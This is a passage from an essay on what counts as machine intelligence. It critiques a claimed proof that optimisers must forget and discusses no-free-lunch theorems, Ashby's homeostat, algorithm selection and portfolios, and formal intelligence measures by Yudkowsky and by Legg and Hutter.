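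The difficult case for the strict argument is a program that uses a fixed method, has no procedure for judging itself, and still handles every problem it is given, including problems of new kinds. A defender of the argument can say that such a program cannot exist in practice, because a method's advantage comes from assumptions about its problems, and some problem will break them. Recognising that a method needs to change is then valuable because it leads to success after the change, and experiments can test whether it does. Or the defender can say that the program would not be intelligent even if it existed. No experiment could count against this second reply, because it only reports how the defender intends to use the word "intelligent". The first reply is better, but it makes recognition a means to success, which is what the objection claimed.

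### A claimed proof from forgetting

A system that changes its method for a new problem should also keep the old method, in case the old problem returns. Ibias claims to prove that optimisers that learn by adjusting weights to reduce an error, including all ordinary neural networks, cannot do this. His subject is *catastrophic forgetting*, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first reported in 1989. He concludes that general intelligence must be reached by some method other than optimisation.

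Ibias defines forgetting very broadly. The term usually refers to an abrupt and drastic loss, but he counts any change in the answers to the old training inputs, so a network that became slightly more accurate on its old task would also have "forgotten" it.

In Ibias's proof, a system is trained on one set of inputs, then on a second set that shares no inputs with the first and poses a different problem. If the system has learned anything, its answers to the new inputs have changed, so its weights have changed. Ibias argues that two different sets of weights that solve different problems give different outputs on every input, so the system's answers to the old inputs must have changed as well.

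The claim about every input is mistaken, because two different rules can still agree in places. For example, 2x and x² are equal when x is 0 or 2. If two sets of weights produce different mappings from inputs to outputs, their outputs need to differ on only one input, which could be one of the new ones. The theorem that Ibias cites for this step would not be enough even if it were true. It states that the weights must be identical if the outputs agree on both the old and the new inputs, but his argument needs the weights to be identical if the outputs agree on the old inputs alone. His proof that optimisers must always overfit, meaning that they do worse on new examples than on the ones they trained on, relies on the same theorem and so also fails.

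A model with two weights is enough for a counterexample. Let its output be

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let both weights start at 0. Gradient descent first trains the model to give 2 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this output, because the model multiplies it by zero, so only w₁ moves, and it goes to 2. Gradient descent then trains the model to give 5 for the input (0, 1). This time w₁ has no effect, and only w₂ moves, to 5. The weights have changed from (2, 0) to (2, 5) and the model has learned the new answer, but it still gives 2 for (1, 0).

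Ibias makes an exception for systems that store each answer in a table, since adding an entry does not change the old ones. The exception does not cover the two-weight model, because it gives an answer for every possible input, such as 11 for (3, 1).

This example works because its two inputs use separate weights. If the second input is (1, 1) instead, with 5 still the right answer, both weights affect the error equally. Starting from (2, 0), gradient descent raises each weight by 1.5 and stops at (3.5, 1.5). The model now gives 3.5 for (1, 0) instead of 2, so it has forgotten its first answer. The weights (2, 3) give the right answer in both cases, and gradient descent finds them if the objective includes the error on both examples. The model forgets because the objective no longer includes the old example, not because weights make forgetting unavoidable.

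Ibias also tests Unsupervised Cognition, an alternative algorithm that he helped to develop. It learned to classify breast cancer data with 95.32 per cent accuracy, then learned a diabetes dataset, and still scored 95.32 per cent on the first. When he reversed the order, its accuracy on the diabetes data also stayed the same, at 69.70 per cent. He explains that the algorithm builds separate representations for each problem, and acknowledges that the experiment is limited. He did not train an optimiser on the same two datasets for comparison.

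His employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Barcelona & Catalonia Startup Hub's company profile, *Avatar Cognition Barcelona SL*, describes a patent-pending model and presents the company's algorithm as a candidate "master algorithm for general intelligence". The paper names the company and thanks Ibias's team there, but declares no conflicts of interest. This interest is a reason to test the algorithm independently, but it has no bearing on the proof, which fails for the reasons above.

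### Forgetting in practice

Forgetting is still a problem for neural networks, even though it is not mathematically necessary. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

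The researchers then changed the procedure. Before each new task, they kept a copy of the current model, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. This technique, known as replay, eliminated the forgetting without any stored data. It has the same effect as including both examples in the objective of the two-weight model. Marek and colleagues also trained a version of Meta's Llama model with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training damaged the model's general knowledge, but penalising changes to its predictions on text it had generated prevented almost all of the damage.

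Replay stops working when a model has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), far more than is usual for its size. When they then trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A version trained on much less text could learn Spanish without this loss. A model with a single weight that computes w(x₁ + x₂) has the same limit. It gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it cannot give 2 for one and 5 for the other, whatever objective it is trained on.

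The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and the training favours the successful ones. The comparison covered three language-model tasks and one simulated robot-arm task. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially.

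Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution nearest to what the model already does. Under both kinds of training, the further a model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, the more it had forgotten. This relationship accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small network they could also work out which set of correct answers would move the model least, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training adjust weights to improve a score, so the results are hard to reconcile with the view that optimisation itself causes the forgetting.

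Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, describe forgetting as inevitable when engineers continue to train a language model, but they mean this as an observation about practice, and they remove much of the forgetting themselves. They found that it is concentrated in the weights a model uses to score tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A small change to the optimiser removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights. In one test, on Korean text, the change and replay together removed about 80 per cent. Correcting the affected weights after training recovered less than 5 per cent, so engineers have to act before the damage occurs.

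These remedies weaken Ibias's case against optimisation, but they do not show that an update rule can detect when its problem has changed. In the four-task experiment, the researchers knew when one task ended and the next began, and they decided when the model should generate examples of earlier tasks. The update rule was the same with or without replay, and it could not detect that the earlier tasks had disappeared from the data.

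## How a system can notice failure and switch methods

In the forgetting experiments, people decided when the training procedure should change. A program can do this itself if a designer adds a *switching rule*, a procedure that monitors a method's performance and determines when to replace it. Switching rules can be useful because no single method is best for every problem, as Wolpert and Macready proved under certain assumptions.

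### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume that there are finitely many candidates and finitely many values a candidate can have. Searches on a digital computer meet both conditions, because the computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. An algorithm, in their definition, is a rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their values, and picks a new one. They measure performance by the values it finds and count only evaluations of new candidates, so computing time and repeat visits don't matter. Finally, they average over every possible objective, giving each the same weight. Under these assumptions, any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ satisfy

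Σ P(v | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(v | f, m, a₂)

where v is a sequence of values, m is the number of evaluations, and the sum runs over all objectives f. Since the two sides are equal for every sequence, the algorithms also have the same average on any score calculated from the sequence, such as the lowest value found.

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, and a search looking for a 1. Seven of the eight possible objectives contain a 1. Written as the values of A, B and C, they are 100, 101, 110, 111, 010, 011 and 001. A search in the order A, B, C finds a 1 at the first evaluation for four of these objectives, at the second for two and at the third for one. The total is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 evaluations, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57. Every other order has the same average. A search that adapts to what it finds does no better, because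 it finds only zeros until it finds a 1.

The result changes if someone knows more about the problem. Suppose the values never fall from left to right, which leaves 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at C always succeeds at the first evaluation, while one that works from A to C needs two on average. On the other four objectives, the search from C needs two evaluations on average and the search from A needs 1.25, so each search still needs 11 evaluations in total across all seven objectives.

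For most of the objectives in Wolpert and Macready's average, knowing the value of one candidate does not help predict the values of its neighbours. Practical problems are usually more regular. One more gram of water changes a loaf only slightly, and gradient descent relies on this kind of regularity. But we cannot assume that a method will work merely because the world has some structure. Wolpert and Macready stress that the choice of algorithm must reflect the particular structure of the problem. An algorithm chosen without knowledge of that structure will suit the problem only by luck.

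They also prove a version for objectives that change during the search. If we average over all the ways the objective could change from one evaluation to the next, no algorithm has an advantage after its first evaluation. An algorithm that performs better than another under some kinds of change must therefore perform worse, on average, under the rest.

These theorems also apply to a system that switches methods, because it is itself a search method. One of Wolpert and Macready's examples is a downhill search that jumps to a random new place once it has examined all the neighbours of a local minimum. The descent and the jump count as one algorithm because a single rule picks each new candidate from the results so far. Averaged over all possible objectives, this algorithm does no better than a search that never switches.

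Two further theorems apply more directly to switching. Suppose a program runs two algorithms for a while and then continues with only one of them. On any fixed objective, keeping the one that has found the better value gives no better results, averaged over all pairs of algorithms, than keeping the one that has found the worse value. This is because very many algorithms could have produced the same record of past results, and they differ in which points they would try next. A switching rule can therefore help only if it contains information, from its designer or from experience, about how its methods behave on the problems it is likely to be used on.

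### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that needs very little of this information. He called it the homeostat, and Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes how it works:

1. Each of four units carries a magnet on a pivot and sends the other three units a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position.
2. Settings in each unit determine how strongly, and in which direction, each incoming current pushes the magnet.
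3. With some settings, the magnets settle at the centre and return there after a push. With others, each movement makes the next one larger and the magnets run away.
4. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to new settings, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers.
5. The switch keeps moving until the magnet returns within its limits. The settings then stay as they are.

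Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 390,625 combinations. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture notes on Ashby's work, describes the design as a double feedback. The first loop runs between the system and its surroundings, as in an animal's ordinary movements. The second loop is a switching rule that runs from the *essential variables*, which must stay within limits for the system to survive, to the settings that control its behaviour.

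Ashby tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections. The magnet became unstable, and the first new setting happened to be stable. After he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it.

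Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons (the flaps that control roll) the wrong way round, it increases every roll and, in his words, will "persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby thought that someone could safely connect such a pilot at random. This might not be safe in practice, since the machine changes its settings only after the roll has become severe.

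The machine's way of finding new settings is also very inefficient. Ashby defined trial and error as a process in which each trial is no better than the one before, "but only different". Suppose that every unit needs the right setting at the same moment and that half the settings in each unit are right. The average number of trials needed then rises from 16 with four units to more than a million with 20. Battle's simulations in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* also took longer as the number of units increased.

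The homeostat also detects failure only when a variable has gone too far, but a method can fail in many other ways. A magnet that swung for ever between 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right would never close the relay, so the settings would never change. Ashby admitted that someone with a little ingenuity could devise unstable behaviour that his machine would keep.

### Choosing a method from the features of the problem

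A program can often avoid trial and error by inspecting the problem before it starts. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave this idea its standard form, and his report appeared as a journal paper the following year. As the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) sets it out, the program measures some features φ(x) of a problem x, and a selection rule S uses these to pick an algorithm:

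A = S(φ(x))

The designer's task is to find a rule S for which the performance p(A, x) is high on the problems that matter.

For the route planner, the selection rule could be a short table:

| Feature of the map | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Every road has the same cost | Breadth-first search |
| Costs differ and none is negative | Dijkstra's algorithm |
| At least one cost is negative | Bellman-Ford |

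With this table, the program would check each road once, find the downhill road on which the electric car recovers energy, and use Bellman-Ford. It would get the right answer without failing first. But someone had to realise that negative weights matter and include them as a feature. The table also would not help with the apology to the host.

*Algorithm Selection for Search* cites a 2003 proof by Guo that the general algorithm selection problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every instance of it. Selection can still be useful within a limited class of problems. According to the survey, the selection rule with the best measured performance is not always the one to choose, because another may generalise better to new problems.

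### Portfolios and programs that search for methods

A *portfolio* is a collection of solvers with some procedure for choosing or combining them. Researchers usually compare it with two standards. The single best solver is the one with the best average over all the test problems. The virtual best solver is an imaginary one that always picks the best method for each problem, with the benefit of hindsight. If a lower score is better, the share of the gap that a selector closes is

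(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best)

For example, if the single best solver produces delivery routes that average 105 kilometres, and a perfect selector would bring that down to 100, a selector that averages 102 has closed 60 per cent of the 5-kilometre gap.

*Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) describes a neural network trained to inspect a set of cities and pick a solver to find the shortest round trip through them. Measured by trip length, the network's choices achieved about 73 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect choice under one time limit and about 66 per cent under another.

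Running several solvers and choosing among their answers also works, but only with a good way of choosing. *When Are We Near Nash* (2026) tested 16 solvers on 64 instances based on Leduc, a small poker game. The task was to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The best single solver succeeded on 51 instances. A portfolio that chose among all 16 solvers' answers succeeded on those 51 and six more. When a different signal was used to choose, the portfolio succeeded on only 49, fewer than the best solver alone.

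Switching between methods can even beat picking the best single method for each instance, if one method continues from where another stopped. *Non-Contiguous Channel Allocation in Multi-Beam Satellites* (2026) describes a portfolio for dividing radio channels among a satellite's beams, in which the methods share the best solution found so far. On five instances under one objective and seven under another, the portfolio beat the best single method for that instance (the "virtual best solver") by up to about 5 per cent. On nearly all of these instances, most of the credit went to a method already in the collection, which did better inside the portfolio because it started from a solution that other methods had improved.

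A *hyper-heuristic* is a program that searches among methods instead of solutions. Some hyper-heuristics choose from existing methods, and others build new ones. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) describes a system close to the second kind. The system examines a sample of problems and writes a solver specialised for similar problems. In one comparison, choosing perfectly from a catalogue of existing solvers achieved 0.9999 of the best quality but took 21.4 times as long as the new solver. The gain therefore came from making a new method, which no rule for choosing from the catalogue could have done. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests why this is possible. The sample supplies knowledge of the problems' structure, and the new solver can perform worse on problems it will never be given.

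### When more computation is worth its cost

A switching rule must also specify how long to persist with a method. Optimisers often keep improving slightly for a very long time, so waiting until all progress stops may be wasteful. More generally, Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action given what it knows, can exist only in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time.

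Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computation itself as something to choose. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work, they developed a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises two conditions under which a computation is not worth doing. Its cost in time may be greater than the expected gain, or its result may be unable to affect what the agent does. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* gives a formula for the simple case in which benefits and costs can be added:

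value of computation = expected improvement in the outcome − cost of the computation

Suppose a driver has found a 50-minute route to the airport, and one more minute of searching has a one-in-five chance of finding a route that is ten minutes shorter. The expected saving is two minutes, which is more than the minute spent searching, so the driver should search. If that search fails, the chance of success in the next minute may be only one in twenty. The expected saving is then half a minute, so the driver should set off. If the only road out of the village runs to the airport without junctions, the driver has no reason to search at all.

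A program can use the same calculation to choose between methods, by comparing the expected benefit of spending another minute on each. To do this, it has to estimate each method's chances of success, and a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong decision. Making the estimate also takes time. The program could first calculate whether the estimate is worth making, but that calculation would take time too, and so on. In practice, designers end this regress with a simple fixed rule, such as a limit on the number of steps without progress.

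### A monitor for gradient descent

In a simple switching rule, a monitor records the objective at every step of gradient descent. If the objective has not fallen by at least 0.001 over the last ten steps, the monitor stops the run and the program tries five random restarts.

The monitor works well on the two-valley objective, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at x = 2, gradient descent slows as it approaches the worse valley, near 0.96. The monitor stops it after about 50 steps. Together, the five restarts then have about a 97 per cent chance of finding the better valley.

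Suppose 20 numbers, each with its own copy of the same objective, all start at 0.072, just on the better side of the ridge near 0.075. The program would do better here without the monitor, because gradient descent would bring all 20 numbers to the best minimum in about 200 steps. But the run starts slowly, since the ground near the top of a ridge is almost level, as it is at the bottom of a valley. The objective falls by only about 0.0005 in the first ten steps, so the monitor stops the run and switches to random restarts, each with about a one in 500,000 chance of finding the best minimum.

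If the monitor allowed 100 steps without progress, the run would escape from the ridge in time. On the earlier problem, however, the program would then waste about 90 more steps in the worse valley. And no fixed limit is always long enough, because a run could start even closer to the top of the ridge and take longer to escape. The designer has to balance false alarms against wasted time, and the right balance depends on which landscapes the program is likely to be used on.

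The monitor can also detect a real failure but apply the wrong remedy. On 15x² with a step size of 0.1, the objective rises at every step, so the monitor stops the run after ten steps. Restarting does not help, because the steps are still too long and almost every new run diverges. On the staircase, the monitor stops a run that has been stuck at 3.5, and the restarts amount to five guesses between 0 and 10, with an 83 per cent chance that at least one lands on a lower stair.

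A better monitor would use more features to tell these cases apart. On 15x² the objective is rising, which suggests that the steps are too long. At the bottom of a valley, the objective is higher a short distance away on both sides, whereas on most of a stair it is level. Near the top of the ridge, it is lower on both sides, so this test would have prevented the false alarm. With 20 numbers, the test takes up to 40 extra evaluations, two for each number. The program could then choose to shorten its steps, compare values instead of slopes, restart or continue. This applies Rice's selection rule in the middle of a run, but it covers only the four situations that the designer thought of.

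None of these tests would detect that the objective had become misleading. Suppose the baker's objective is to minimise the number of faults that customers report, and a new recipe is so bad that most customers leave. Reports fall every week, so a monitor that tracks only this number records steady progress and leaves the method alone. To detect the failure, it would need other information, such as the number of loaves sold.

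### The regress

On the strict argument, gradient descent isn't intelligent because its rule is fixed and it can't recognise when the rule no longer suits the problem. But the monitor's rule is also fixed. A programmer could add a second rule that lengthens the wait after a false alarm, but that rule would be fixed too, as would a third rule for adjusting the second. A real machine can't have infinitely many levels, so it must have a top level that nothing checks. It is hard to see how a stack of fixed rules could be intelligent if a single fixed rule can't be.

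A formal definition of adaptive software has the same feature. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, describe a self-adaptive system as one that generates a sequence of versions, each at least as adaptive and at least as good as the last. In their notation,

Sᵢ = S₀ ⊗ Sᵢ₋₁

so each new version Sᵢ comes from combining the original system S₀ with the previous version. S₀ contains the procedure that makes the improvements, and it stays the same throughout. The procedure also needs access to some representation of the system's goals, which the definition takes as given.

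Ashby noticed that his homeostat could be described in two ways. If we look only at the magnets, it changes from one way of behaving to another until it finds a stable one, but if we include the positions of the switches, it has a single permanent way of behaving, like an ordinary stable machine. Whether it changes its method therefore depends on whether we count the rewiring as part of the method. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), an introduction to a later paper of his, says that Ashby attributed the machine's new behaviour purely to randomisation at the upper level, not to any innate tendency to change itself.

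The regress is a problem for the strict argument, but it does not show that rules for switching methods are worthless. The same regress would apply to people. If the brain follows the laws of physics, as Liebmann assumed, then fixed laws govern how a person notices a mistake and changes approach. Supporters of the strict argument who want to count people as intelligent therefore have to accept some fixed rules for switching and explain why those rules are good enough.

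One possible answer is that intelligence comes in degrees. The homeostat has a little more than the automatic pilot, because it can recover when someone reverses the connections. This is plausible, and it removes the need to find a level at which intelligence begins. But the number of levels is a poor measure of intelligence, because a badly tuned monitor has one more level than plain gradient descent and can still do worse. Gabor and colleagues offer a better comparison, in which one system is at least as adaptive as another if it meets its goals in every situation where the other does. This comparison can't rank two systems if each succeeds where the other fails. It also depends on what systems achieve, not on whether they recognise anything, so someone who answers the regress in this way has moved a long way towards the view that intelligence is effective search across many conditions.

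Another answer is that a few levels are enough because the world has structure. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no switching rule helps on average over all possible problems, but nobody has to solve them all. If methods usually fail in a small number of recognisable ways, a fixed rule that detects those failures can work very well. Each extra level also takes time to run, and at some point another one would take more time than it saved. This is a good reason to stop adding levels, and the portfolios show that even a single level can bring real gains.

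All these successes, however, are within a problem domain that people had chosen in advance. Whitacre (2009), in *Survival of the flexible*, argues that much of the practical success of nature-inspired search methods, such as genetic algorithms, comes from designers who adapt them to each new problem. He was interested in changes too large for the program to handle, which needed "human creativity and insight". More of this work is now automatic, as the system that writes specialised solvers shows, but that system still starts with a sample of problems and a measure of quality. The evidence suggests that a few fixed levels are enough for changes of the first three degrees, as long as somebody has anticipated the kind of failure, but it gives little reason to think they are enough when the problem is of another kind.

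The switching rule can also be learned. In *Algorithm selection using reinforcement learning*, Lagoudakis and Littman (2000) let a program learn from experience which algorithm to use, since the fastest one can depend on the size of the problem, the kind of input and the computer. The selector for the travelling salesman problem is also learned. A programmer therefore doesn't have to write the switching rule, but a fixed training procedure still produces it. For the neural network, that procedure reduces an error, so optimisation has produced a rule for choosing between optimisers. If that rule can recognise unsuitable methods, it counts against the claim that recognition must come from something other than optimisation. The regress remains, because the training procedure cannot recognise when it is itself unsuitable.

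Some AI systems now rewrite parts of their own methods, and a program that could rewrite every part of itself would go further. Gabor and colleagues mention a variant of their definition in which each version of a system improves itself, without a permanent S₀, but they do not explore it. No rule in such a system would be permanent, although at any moment some rule would be making the changes. The system would also need to test whether a new version is better than the old one. If the test were wrong, the system could replace a good method with a bad one, and then use the bad one to judge the next change.

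## Intelligence as efficient search across many goals

If every stack of switching rules has a fixed rule at the top, we could judge a system by what it achieves, how much effort this takes and how many kinds of problem it can handle, rather than by how it chooses its method. Several AI researchers have defined intelligence in roughly this way.

### Keeping a search from exploding

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon say a problem consists of a test that identifies a solution, such as checkmate, and a generator that produces candidates. The generator usually offers several options at each step, so the number of possible sequences multiplies. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each turn who looks six turns ahead faces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Considering only the three most promising moves each time reduces this to 729.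 Newell and Simon say the task of intelligence is to prevent the explosion in the number of sequences.

A large search is therefore not a sign of intelligence. Some chess programs of the time examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. On this account, a problem requires intelligence because a solver without it would have to search for a very long time.

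Newell and Simon give the example of solving simple equations, such as 7x + 3 = 2x + 18. One generator could try numbers until one fits. A better generator subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 3 and divides by 5, which gives x = 3 without any wrong steps. Newell and Simon say that this procedure "exhibits considerable intelligence". On the strict argument, it would have none, because it does the same thing to every equation of this kind and never checks whether it suits the problem.

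The better generator saves effort by using information about the problem's structure. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can be more intelligent than another at finding them, though it may be luckier. Two decades later, Wolpert and Macready formalised a similar point in their no-free-lunch theorem.

Newell and Simon also discuss a problem where the solver has to change its approach. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the solver has to work out whether 31 tiles, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

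Newell and Simon would give a system that found this argument "high marks for intelligence". Supporters of the strict argument would too, because the system would have dropped a hopeless method. But Newell and Simon suggest that the solver may still be searching, now among ways of representing the problem instead of ways of placing the tiles. They admitted that researchers knew very little about how such a search would work. If they are right, changing the method is itself a kind of search, and the two views of intelligence are more similar than they seem.

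Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about brute force in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of moves per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its win shows that a system can get excellent results without being selective. This is consistent with Newell and Simon's account of intelligence, but it means that a measure of intelligence needs to consider both the result and the effort.

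### Optimisation power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the result. As he explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. If the outcomes are equally likely, the formula is

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

and the answer is in bits. Suppose that the baker could make 1,000 different loaves. The best has an optimisation power of log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. The tenth best has about 6.6 bits, and the 500th best has one. Each extra bit means that an outcome this good is half as likely to happen by chance.

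Measured optimisation power depends on what would have happened by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* represents this with a "default distribution", which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. For example, gradient descent on the two-valley objective, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, can get stuck in the worse valley, near x = 0.96. If x would otherwise have been anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, about 20 per cent of the range is at least as good, so the optimisation power is about 2.3 bits. If the range is −10 to 10, only about 4 per cent is at least as good, and the same run has about 4.7 bits. Two such figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same default distribution.

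Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems. He regards the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

A reader objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits of optimisation in a single domain. His full definition also requires the system to use its resources efficiently and to be able to optimise across many domains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, shortens the efficiency condition to "optimization power divided by resources used" in *What is Intelligence?*.

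### The tiger and the asteroid

Yudkowsky uses animals to explain the condition about domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Deep Blue is like the bee because it only played chess.

He also compares an asteroid with a tiger. If people push an asteroid off course, it does not push itself back. If a person runs away from a tiger, the tiger follows, and if the person climbs a tree, it waits underneath. William James would have grouped the asteroid with the iron filings and the tiger with Romeo. But the tiger cannot counter a tank or a piece of poisoned meat. Similarly, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table if the rules had allowed it, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this.

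Yudkowsky also judges intelligence by what happens when the problem changes. He expects an intelligent system to do well even when it meets something new or the rules change a little. The tiger can deal with a moving target and some new obstacles. The poisoned meat is a change of the third degree, because it breaks the assumption that what smells like food is safe to eat. The tiger's method runs as usual and gives the wrong answer, as Dijkstra's algorithm can on a map with a road of negative length.

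Unlike supporters of the strict argument, Yudkowsky does not require the tiger to realise that its method has failed. Tigers born with a dislike of the poison would do as well on his definition as tigers that became suspicious of free meat.

Yudkowsky offers this definition as a proposal for what people should mean by "intelligence", so the fact that many people use the word differently does not refute it. But he also cannot refute the strict argument just by leaving recognition out of his definition. It is better to compare the definitions by how useful they are.

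*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* calls for a definition that allows comparisons of degree, applies to minds unlike ours and gives credit for creative shortcuts. It objects to IQ tests as a general measure because they are standardised on people. It says the Wright brothers would have made a similar mistake if they had judged their aeroplane by a test standardised on pigeons.

### Dividing by resources

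The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation power by the resources used makes little sense. He suggested using a *production function* instead, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. Yudkowsky largely conceded the objection, calling division "a very naive method".

He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably better designed. If each guess takes one operation, random guessing takes about 2⁴⁰ operations, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so the first mind is hardly better than guesswork. Reaching 80 bits by guessing takes about 2⁸⁰ operations, which is 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency, which compares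 a system with a random search, would easily distinguish the two minds.

Dividing bits by guesses also makes a system look less intelligent the longer it runs. A program that guesses at random gets about 10 bits from a thousand guesses and about 20 from a million. Its bits per guess fall by a factor of 500, although the program is no less intelligent.

As a fallback, Yudkowsky ranks systems without scoring them. One system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This is reasonable, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as when one system achieves more and the other uses fewer resources.

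He also doubted that a production function would do better, because it requires units for inputs and outputs. These are hard to find for ideas and designs, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists can use market prices, but then somebody in the market has to judge what an idea is worth, which also takes intelligence. Hanson answered that a production function was still much closer to reality than division, but neither man produced a usable number.

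Another objection, from a reader called Toby, is that a task requiring more bits of optimisation power may be easier. Suppose one task is to output ten million identical bits, and another is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two sequences satisfy the first task, all 0s and all 1s, so producing either takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. Far more sequences make a pleasant song, so producing one takes fewer. Yet a few lines of code can repeat a bit ten million times, while writing a song seems much harder.

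Yudkowsky replied that the task with only two solutions seems easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only guess and be told "right" or "wrong". This is a good defence of optimisation power as a measure of how rare an outcome is, but it also means that a trivial program can score almost ten million bits with almost no computation. Bits and efficiency, the first two parts of the definition, are therefore not enough to rule the program out. That depends on the requirement to work across many domains, and Yudkowsky does not give a formula for combining results from different domains.

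### A formula for many environments

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, provide such a formula. They start from their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's intelligence is then

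Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays more than 1 in total.
- C(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
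- 2^(−C(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer program can produce and that keeps to the limit on rewards.

Two toy environments show how the formula compares a specialist with a generalist. In both, the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each of ten rounds. Environment A gives a reward of 0.1 for every 1, and environment B gives the same reward for every 0. Suppose the shortest programs for A and B are 3 and 4 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the numbers simple. The specialist always plays 1. The generalist plays 0 first, then repeats its last action if that action was rewarded and switches if it was not.

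| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A (weight 1/8) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward in B (weight 1/16) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The generalist wastes a round in A finding out what pays, so the specialist beats it there, but the generalist has the higher total.

A change of problem needs no separate treatment, because the sum already includes environments whose programs change their own rules partway through. If an environment rewards choosing 1 in the first five rounds and 0 in the last five, the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.8.

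Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, which gets a very low total. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. A simple learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually takes that action, would score higher than an agent that acts at random. *Universal Intelligence*, their longer 2007 paper, compares Deep Blue with Kasparov. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

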